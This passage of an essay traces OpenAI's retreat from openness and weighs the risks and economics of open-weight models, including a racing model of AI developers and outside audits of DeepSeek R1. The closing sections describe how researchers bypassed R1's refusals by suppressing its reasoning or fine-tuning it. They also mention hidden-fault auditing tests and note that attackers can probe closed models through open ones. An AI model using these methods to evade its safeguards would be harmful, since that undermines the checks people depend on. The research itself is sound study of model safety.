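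The emails also show a practical motive for the public message. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". In his January email, Sutskever recommended sharing everything in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". The founders may well have believed in openness and also found it useful for hiring, since many academics want to publish. But once a laboratory has recruited its researchers and its results are worth money, it has to weigh the recruiting advantage against strong reasons for secrecy.

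OpenAI soon qualified its message. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* who had asked whether the laboratory was giving away all its research. He wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI went further on an early mission page, which mentions a staff of 60 and probably dates from around July 2017, when the laboratory had 55. The page said OpenAI would not keep information private "for private benefit", but expected in the long term to create formal processes for withholding technologies when there were safety concerns. This is a fair standard for judging OpenAI's later decisions, because it permits secrecy for safety but not for profit.

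OpenAI (2024) published the January exchange in a reply to Musk's lawsuit, as proof that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The emails support that claim about Musk, but they don't show what the public, the recruits or the other donors understood. OpenAI also ended its quotation just before the words about recruitment.

### The cost of computing

The founders announced $1 billion in pledges and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a larger figure to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors.

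In 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and found that it needed far more computing power than expected. Sutskever explained the difficulty in a June email that OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Large computer clusters had previously been useful mainly for running many experiments at once, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to use a whole cluster for one experiment a hundred times bigger. The smallest cluster needed to compete had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

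In July he asked to increase the number of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training, from 600 to 5,000. He estimated the cost at $12 million for equipment and up to $6 million to run it over the following year. Spending would then have to rise exponentially, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for AGI. The non-profit could afford the immediate request, but $10 billion was about seventy times everything it had raised.

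Musk and the others agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, but not on who should control it. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive, and his colleagues refused because they believed no individual should have absolute control over AGI. He left in February 2018. OpenAI chose which messages to publish in its own defence, so this history is partial, but the emails leave little doubt that Musk supported a for-profit in some form.

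Concern about China added to the financial pressure. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's ambitions in AI, warned that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit to government project, all of which leave little room for publishing the most valuable results.

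### The Charter and the capped-profit company

In its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, while sharing more work on safety, policy and standards. Sutskever's private position from 2016 had become official policy. OpenAI also promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it.

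OpenAI had nothing to sell at that point, and its promise to assist a competitor would be odd for a company bent on profit, which supports the safety explanation. But its leaders had known for almost a year that they would probably need investors, and publishing less would suit investors too. The mission description in the non-profit's tax returns changed at the same time. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared successive returns and found that those for 2016 and 2017 included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", which OpenAI dropped in 2018.

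In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and any profit beyond the caps would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI argued that donations could never have paid for the necessary computing power and staff. It pointed out that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took over 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1 had two years earlier. It had also warned investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over profit.

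The argument convincingly explains why OpenAI needed outside capital, but not why it closed its models. A company can raise money and still publish, but investors expect revenue, and it is hard to charge much for a model that anyone can download. The new structure kept a version of the first promise, non-profit control, and gave the company a lasting reason to retreat from the second, open release.

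By April 2020, OpenAI had also amended the legal purpose in its articles. The newer text refers to distributing the technology for the public benefit and no longer mentions open source. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* relies on this text in opposing the later restructuring.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 was a language model that continued any text a user gave it, often in fluent, plausible English. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and said it would not yet release the full version, because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations in bulk. It published a paper and a small version, then released larger ones over nine months. A model's size is the number of its weights, also called parameters.

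| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released version |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

This was an early example of a staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and checks for harm before going further. Between the stages, OpenAI worked with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University found that people considered the model's false news stories fairly credible, and that the largest version was only slightly more convincing than the previous one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. When it released the full model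 in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Several explanations fit that result. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, as many researchers said at the time, and some of them accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The delay may have given people time to prepare. Or misuse may have happened where OpenAI could not see it. Nobody released the full model at once for comparison, so the episode cannot show that staging prevented any harm.

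The staged release of GPT-2 showed how little control one developer has over when a model becomes available. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates trained and released their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had published enough for them to do so. By the time it released the last version, withholding it protected very little.

OpenAI had a weaker commercial motive for withholding GPT-2 than for any of its later decisions. It set up its capped-profit company less than a month after announcing GPT-2, but it did not sell the model and released the full version for free within the year.

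### GPT-3 and GPT-4

In May 2020, OpenAI published a long paper describing GPT-3's design and its size of 175 billion parameters, but did not release the weights. From June, selected customers could pay to use the model through a programming interface. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* attributes the tighter access of these years to growing concern about misuse and safety.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 through an interface instead of releasing the model. It said that sales would help pay for its research, that the model was too large and expensive for most people to run, and that an interface would let OpenAI respond to misuse. All three were sound, but only the last was about safety. In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft, its main investor, an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology. Keeping the weights from the public may have limited misuse, but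 preventing misuse did not require making Microsoft's licence exclusive.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also stopped publishing the science behind its models. The technical report contained test scores and a discussion of risks, but no details of the model's size, training data, hardware or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. Sutskever told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at that point, though he expected safety to matter more as models improved. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in the past.

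The safety argument for this secrecy has some force, since the training details would have helped others build models as strong as GPT-4 without its safeguards. They would also have helped outside researchers trace the model's faults. But OpenAI had said on its early mission page that it would not withhold information for private benefit, and it plainly broke that promise six years later when it gave competition as a reason for secrecy. One defence, which would follow from Altman's email of May 2015, is that staying ahead serves the mission because a less careful company might otherwise build AGI first. That defence would also justify almost any secrecy that helps OpenAI win, so outsiders could never use the promise to hold the company to account.

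### The return to open weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In the meantime it had published the weights of some other systems, such as the speech transcription model Whisper. The new models could reason through problems in several steps, and the smaller one could run on a good laptop.

Altman had already expressed doubts about OpenAI's approach in January, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and attracted worldwide attention. Answering questions on Reddit, he said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not the highest priority. At the launch in August, OpenAI emphasised privacy, customisation and lower costs for users with few resources, and Altman welcomed the prospect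 of people building on American technology that reflected democratic values.

These reasons are partly about public benefit and partly commercial. Developers who wanted to run models on their own machines had been choosing Chinese and other open models, and OpenAI risked losing them. Commercial pressure, which had helped lead OpenAI to keep GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed, now favored open release.

Safety did affect the decision. OpenAI postponed the release for further testing and fine-tuned the larger model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Even so, OpenAI took little commercial risk. Its best closed models were already stronger than the released ones, and it launched GPT-5 two days later. It also kept the training data and code private. In effect, OpenAI's policy became to sell its strongest system and give away a weaker one. This is close to what Sutskever proposed in 2016, and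 a company motivated only by profit would do much the same.

### The restructuring of 2025

By late 2024 OpenAI's leaders wanted to replace the capped-profit company with a more conventional one. In its letter to the attorney general, OpenAI said that many potential investors had declined to invest because the existing structure did not offer ordinary shares. Others had invested on condition that the structure changed soon. The first plan would have ended the non-profit's control, and critics including former employees objected. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control.

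OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that must consider its mission and the wider public as well as its shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object after obtaining 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) gives most importance to the requirement that the company's directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The campaigners still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, though much better than the original proposal.

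This change was about money and control, and safety concerns did not call for it. The safety gains came from the conditions that regulators attached. On paper, the original promise survives in reduced form, since the Foundation controls a business in which others own most of the shares.

OpenAI now relies mainly on the third promise. In its letter, it described the free version of ChatGPT as a way of "ensuring broad distribution of AI's benefits" and counted more than 500 million users. Free access is a benefit, and probably reaches more people than published weights would have. But in 2015 Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone so that no single entity would hold overwhelming power. Free access to ChatGPT is a narrower benefit than that, because all its users depend on OpenAI.

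### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024. He accused it of breaking a founding agreement to remain a non-profit and keep its technology open, and cited the secrecy around GPT-4. He withdrew that case in June and brought a new one in federal court in August. By the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, the dispute was mainly about money and control. Musk, who had donated $38 million, argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* recounts that his lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI replied that Musk's donations had come without conditions, that it had needed the capital, and that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit under his control.

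The nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, because he had sued too late. He had three years to bring the case, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with a related claim against Microsoft.

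The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk was asking for up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), but neither remedy would have made any model's weights public. A court that did rule on openness would have to consider Musk's "Yup" and decide what "when applicable" means in the 2015 certificate.

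Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk learned of the plans is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026. Even if Musk wins, the appeals court would probably send the case back to Oakland, where another trial could consider the claims that this jury never reached.

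## How sharing affects the race between developers

Alexander objected in 2015 that sharing, as OpenAI planned, would take away the lead a careful developer needed for safety testing. Two years earlier, researchers at the University of Oxford had built a mathematical model of a race between AI developers. One of the researchers, Nick Bostrom, later examined openness.

### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

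Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness as several separate choices. A laboratory can share its science and source code, its safety methods, its estimates of what its systems can do, or its goals and plans, while keeping the rest private. The paper appeared in 2017, when most leading developers presented their research at conferences and gave away much of their code. Bostrom asked what would happen if they became somewhat more open.

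Bostrom expects sharing to have mostly good effects in the short run. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so publishing them lets more people use existing techniques straight away. Over a period long enough for new research, the effect depends on who decides to share. If a law or custom pushed every developer to publish, companies might spend less on discoveries they could not keep to themselves, and Bostrom cannot tell whether progress would speed up or slow down. If a single developer published more than its commercial interest required, he thinks progress would probably speed up, although he cites an economic model in which such sharing drives out more private research than it replaces.

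He considers two problems that very advanced AI would create in the long run. The control problem is how to make a system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever commands the system uses it for the common good.

In his view, openness about science and code makes the control problem harder because it brings competitors closer together. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test, and nobody can start on it until the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can add it and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would lose first place to a less careful competitor. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

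Bostrom accepts that openness makes a small group less likely to capture the benefits of AI. But openness also makes it harder for the world to act together, which could be disastrous if some future technology makes attack much easier than defence.

He is sceptical of Altman's idea that many AIs would restrain one another. Rivalry between modern humans did not protect the other human species that lived alongside them, and rivalry between AIs might not protect people either. AIs built from the same published design may also share the same flaw.

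| What a developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's long-run view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Makes a monopoly less likely | Shrinks the leader's lead | Probably harmful close to the arrival of very advanced AI, less so long before |
| Safety methods | Every developer can use them | May reveal other secrets | Good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | May intensify the race | Mixed |
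| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust one another | None that he stresses | Generally good |

These views give future generations the same weight as people alive today. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about the living has a stronger reason to want powerful AI soon and its benefits spread widely. A closer race therefore looks more attractive to that person.

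A laboratory could share its research early and stop later, since work published long before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway. Sutskever had proposed much the same to his colleagues at OpenAI. Bostrom points out that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, nobody can rely on its openness as a promise to share the finished technology. This is a drawback because rivals who believed such a promise would have less reason to rush, since they would benefit even if they lost.

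### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the race. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. The result is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s.

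A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore hold back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which means that the leader can afford a safety level of at most

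s = D / e

or complete safety if D is larger than e.

If enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, the highest safety level at which it can keep its lead is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety level to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Staying behind is worth the same, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, and it would prefer that to the 0.3 it would get from the leader's victory. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's highest workable safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

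Armstrong and colleagues also derive the average risk when luck determines each team's capability. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.4.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 60% | 84% |
| Only their own | 82% | 89% |
| Everybody's | 73% | 87% |

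In this example, adding teams increases the danger because the best two are likely to be closer together. The teams are also safest when they know least, because a team that can't see how close its rivals are can't respond to a narrow gap. This is why Bostrom has a mixed view of openness about capabilities, which helps the public prepare but also lets each competitor see how hard it has to compete.

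Armstrong and colleagues did not model publication directly. In their terms, a leader that publishes its methods reduces its lead, D, and may bring new teams into the race. But they also suggest sharing discoveries as a way to build trust, which would reduce enmity, e. If sharing cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 and the enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader could still maintain a safety level of 0.4. The effect on the lead is more dependable than the effect on enmity, though, because a hostile rival can use published code without trusting the people who wrote it.

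The model leaves out a lot, as its creators acknowledge. It describes a single race with one finish, whereas companies now release new AI systems every few months and learn from each. It includes no regulator and no outside researchers who might make safety easier to achieve. It also assumes that every precaution slows development, although customers may prefer a system that reliably does what they ask.

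The model's most important omission is what the winner does with its AI, because the race ends once the first AI works safely. In the model, a team without rivals would take every precaution and the risk would fall to zero, even if that team then used its AI to rule everyone else. The model also leaves out people who belong to none of the teams. It is therefore useful for thinking about accidents during a race, but it cannot show that a world with a single dominant developer would be better.

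### Openness as a protection against concentrated power

Supporters of openness often fear that winner more than an accident. Musk told Levy in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". The argument made by LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, does not depend on superintelligence. In a statement that CSET quotes, he expects people to get nearly everything they read and watch through AI systems. He considers it much more dangerous for a few companies to own those systems than for someone to misuse an open one. Some people who worry about AI accidents share the concern. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, a response to Bostrom's paper for the Future of Life Institute, called the fear of concentrated power over AGI justified.

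Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, is the most prominent recent statement of the case for open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. They also argue that relying on a few closed models leaves society with "a small number of single points of failure". In an interview with Hall for the *Scientific American* article *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

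A customer who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices, changes its rules or goes out of business. Customers who never download one may still get better terms from a closed provider that knows they could switch. Open weights protect customers in these ways without a regulator having to act, and they offer protection from governments as well as companies.

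Releasing a model does not redistribute the computers needed to run it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. A university with a copy of a leading model might run it for a few research groups, while a cloud company can run it for millions of customers or use huge numbers of AI agents on its own projects. CSET adds that many organisations lack the data and computing power to fine-tune models thoroughly, let alone train new ones. They depend on the original developer for the next version, which that developer may decide not to release.

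Bostrom argued in 2017 that the political effect of openness would depend on what was scarce. If ideas are scarce, publishing them helps small groups. He illustrates this with a simple model, to which we can add example numbers. Suppose that building an AI takes three new ideas and that a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each. A group of ten such researchers has about a 65% chance of finding each. The group is about 276 times as likely as the individual to find all three (28% against 0.1%). If two of the ideas are already public, the group is only about 6.5 times as likely to succeed.

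If computing power is scarce, publishing ideas removes the one advantage a clever newcomer might have had over the owners of large data centres. Influence over AI would then follow existing wealth and political power more closely. Some people would welcome that because it makes a sudden takeover by one laboratory less likely, but it is far from the equality Musk described.

So far computing power has been the tighter constraint at the frontier, as OpenAI discovered in 2017. Open weights have therefore spread the use of AI much more widely than the ability to build it. Wider use still protects against a company that abuses its position as a supplier, but much less against a company or state that trains a stronger system and keeps it secret. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in July 2026 that his greatest fear is an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI,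 and that whether the government also releases weights is irrelevant to that danger.

### Why companies give models away

A company that pays to train a leading model and then gives it away usually expects something in return. Bostrom lists several possible benefits, including easier hiring, which OpenAI's founders also had in mind. Doing original research also keeps a company's staff able to understand and use research done elsewhere. The company may also own something that becomes more valuable when the technology is free. For example, a software firm may give away a program and charge for technical support.

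Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, benefits from open models because every downloaded model needs hardware to run on, and thousands of organisations running their own models make a broader market than a few giant customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the July letter, writing that open models strengthen safety and enable "sovereignty" (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which also signed, rent out computers that customers use to run open models. These interests explain why so many companies liked the letter's arguments, but they don't make those arguments wrong.

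Meta released its models largely for defensive reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost it little revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, the way Meta's phone apps depend on Apple's rules. If outside programmers improved Meta's models and built tools for them, Meta could use the results in its own products. These reasons don't commit the company to releasing everything, and in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta signed the 2026 letter and still releases some models, including Muse Glimmer, which Hedlin links to as an example of a model small enough for a personal device.

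Free weights give Chinese developers a way into foreign markets. A business abroad may hesitate to send its data to a server in China, but it can run a Chinese model on its own machines. American limits on chip sales may also give these developers a motive to release weights, since a company short of chips can let users supply the computing power. The developers can still charge for convenience, as Moonshot did at first with Kimi K3.

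Companies find it harder to support themselves on open models alone. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because investors doubt that a free product will make money. Open release is easiest for companies that earn money elsewhere or have a patron, and many of those companies are already large. This makes it less likely that openness will produce many independent developers at the frontier.

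Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that closed developers stand to gain if governments look harder at open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Two days after the Axios story, OpenAI's rivals published the July letter, which OpenAI soon signed but Anthropic did not. Amodei denied wanting to shield his company's business and said it had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with the signatories that such models strengthen competition "at least for some use cases".

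### Customers and prices

Many developers around the world have adopted Chinese open models. Hall cites a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can choose among many companies' models.

That figure measures tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and it probably overstates the models' share of the whole market. People who use OpenRouter are looking for alternatives, while many large businesses buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A cheap model also attracts high-volume, low-value work, so a large share of tokens can mean a small share of spending. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that open models are used mainly by hobbyists and researchers.

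Price is much of the appeal of open models. In July 2026, businesses with high bills for closed models were increasingly looking to open ones, according to Constellation Research's note *Anthropic*. Once a model's weights are public, any hosting company can offer it, so none can charge much more than the cost of running it. The developer of a closed model doesn't face this competition and can add a margin to pay for research.

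It is less clear how far open models have forced closed developers to cut prices. Closed developers also compete with one another, and better chips and more efficient software would have lowered costs anyway. Open models probably affect prices most for routine work, where customers can accept a slightly weaker model. They put less pressure on the price of the best systems, because nobody else offers an equivalent. A closed developer can therefore avoid low-priced competition by staying ahead, which gives it another reason to develop new models quickly.

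### Copying a closed model

Rivals can learn from a model even when its weights are private. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions or tasks, collects its answers and trains another model on them. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities using much less computing power than the original training took. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

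In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Fortune (2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, many about programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to TechInformed. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek earlier that month.

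Anthropic made a larger allegation in June, in a letter to two senators. According to a wire report carried by Euronext, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Qwen is also one of the best-known families of open-weight models, so any abilities copied from Claude could end up in weights that anyone can download.

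Alibaba did not immediately respond to the wire service, and it had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* by the time the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was common throughout the industry. China's Commerce Ministry later responded similarly to American accusations about Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry flatly rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries.

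The public has seen Anthropic's totals but not the records behind them, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Its account gives specific dates and numbers, and the replies have mostly defended distillation in general without disputing them. Even accurate totals would not show how much the copying helped, because a laboratory can collect millions of answers and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers.

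The signatories of the July letter defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying. Hedlin suggests that closed developers let American open-weight laboratories pay to train on the closed models' outputs. This would compensate the closed developers for some of their losses but also spread their models' abilities faster.

In the racing model, distillation reduces the leader's advantage, D, regardless of what the leader publishes. But its effect is limited, because a follower learns only what the leader's model can already do. Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but cannot take them past it, because they lack the chips to train a stronger model themselves.

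### Whether openness has sped up the leaders

Open release has clearly helped developers who trail the leaders. A company can download a strong model at almost no cost and spend its money on improving it. The effect on the leaders is much less certain, because nobody can observe how fast they would have moved if every model had stayed closed.

There are signs that open models put pressure on leading developers. Kimi K3 "rattled Silicon Valley" by coming close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and DeepSeek's success in 2025 preceded OpenAI's return to open weights. These events changed what companies said and released, but they are not evidence that any leading developer trained its next model sooner or tested it less.

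Openness could also slow the leading developers by reducing their revenue. CSET lists this as a risk to investment in expensive research, and Bostrom could not resolve this medium-term effect. The strongest models are still closed and their developers keep improving them, so any lost revenue has not stopped that work. A milder but more visible effect is that OpenAI stopped publishing its methods in 2023 for fear of helping competitors, which deprived other leading developers of ideas they might have used.

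Open models have probably sped up the leaders a little, mainly by making it hard to charge a high price for anything but the best system, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety depends on its distance from the second team. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are one another's closest rivals, so each would still have a close competitor without open-weight developers.

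Open models would matter more if the closed developers agreed to slow down together. The best open-weight model is about three months behind, so the closed developers could lose their lead during a joint pause of six months. The lead might last longer if the followers rely heavily on distillation, because they would have no new models to copy. How long the closed developers could pause and stay ahead therefore depends on how much Chinese developers have learned from American models, which Anthropic and the Chinese government disagree about.

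## What outsiders can check, and what developers can no longer see

Goertzel and Pitt had no measurements when they argued that many reviewers catch faults a small team misses. Researchers have since examined many downloaded models, and several teams have hidden faults in models to test whether auditors could find them. Outsiders with the weights have learned things an ordinary interface would not have shown them, but they often miss faults that someone has tried to conceal.

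### What weights allow that an interface does not

A researcher with the weights has several options that a user of an interface lacks:

- Reading internal activity. Each layer of the calculation produces intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can record them and train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognise the pattern that accompanies deception, for example.
- Making controlled changes. Researchers can alter some activations, or fine-tune the model on a few chosen examples, and see how its behaviour changes. This helps them to separate causes from coincidences.
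- Repeating an experiment exactly. A downloaded file stays the same, whereas a company can update or withdraw a hosted model while people are still studying it.
- Testing without restrictions. Nobody limits the number of requests, filters the answers or closes an account because the questions look dangerous.

Specialists call this white-box access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) concludes that it allows the most accurate evaluations. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their models in good faith, and put legal or technical barriers in their way.

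### What outsiders learned about DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Casper and colleagues searched the model's technical report for five kinds of safeguard suited to open weights, such as filtering dangerous training data, and found no mention of any. DeepSeek may have used such safeguards without reporting them, but the public had to rely heavily on outsiders' tests.

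On DeepSeek's own service, R1 refused to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, or repeated the Chinese government's position. From the outside, users could not tell whether the model had learned this censorship or a filter around it was responsible. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that open weights make it easier to find the boundary between a model and its filters, which stays hidden in a closed model.

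Researchers ran R1's weights without DeepSeek's filters and found that the model still censored itself. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1 and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored about 13% of them, which suggests that much of the behaviour came from R1's later training. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers chose prompts that R1 tends to censor.

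*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined how a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 refuses queries. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in 96% of refusals the reasoning section was empty. It was also empty before many ordinary answers, so the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning. The model then refused only 3 of 100 queries. Skipping the reasoning made a refusal more likely but was rarely enough to cause one, which the researchers could not have learned just by collecting refusals.

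On other topics, R1 does reason but leaves some of the content out of its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counted relevant keywords in the reasoning and the final answer for the 99 most frequently censored topics, and found more in the reasoning for nearly every topic. Some of that gap may reflect length, since the reasoning tends to be longer than the answer.

Independent groups also changed the behaviour by fine-tuning R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions. The resulting models refused fewer political questions and kept their ability to reason.

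Besides being censored, R1 answered a substantial portion of unsafe requests, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). The paper also reported some evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3, which raises the question of whether training a model to reason can weaken its safeguards. Outsiders could have compared the two models through an interface if DeepSeek had allowed it, but their work on the source of the censorship depended much more on having the weights.

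R1 is good evidence that outsiders can learn about a model by studying it, but weaker evidence that they will catch its most serious faults. People already suspected a Chinese chatbot of political censorship, so they knew which questions to ask.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Programmers can fix open-source software by rewriting the faulty line, but a model has no such line. None of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, for example, is an instruction to avoid discussing Tiananmen. Investigators need tools to interpret the parameters, and they usually need some idea of what to look for. Most also lack the training data. The usual remedy for a fault is more training, which may suppress it in the situations that someone has tested but leave it in others.

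Corrections are also harder to install than software updates, because many users have fine-tuned the model for their own purposes. They cannot add a correction to their version, so they may have to repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected model. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models underlie a large share of applications, one flaw can make many of them fail together.

The number of people who could review a model is also a poor guide to how many do. Casper and colleagues expect anyone monitoring the whole open-weight ecosystem to face up to thousands of new models a day. A famous model such as R1 attracts dozens of research teams, but an obscure variant may attract none. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can also use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. They judge that wider access makes the discovery of harmful flaws more likely but "not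 guaranteed".

### Models released with their training data

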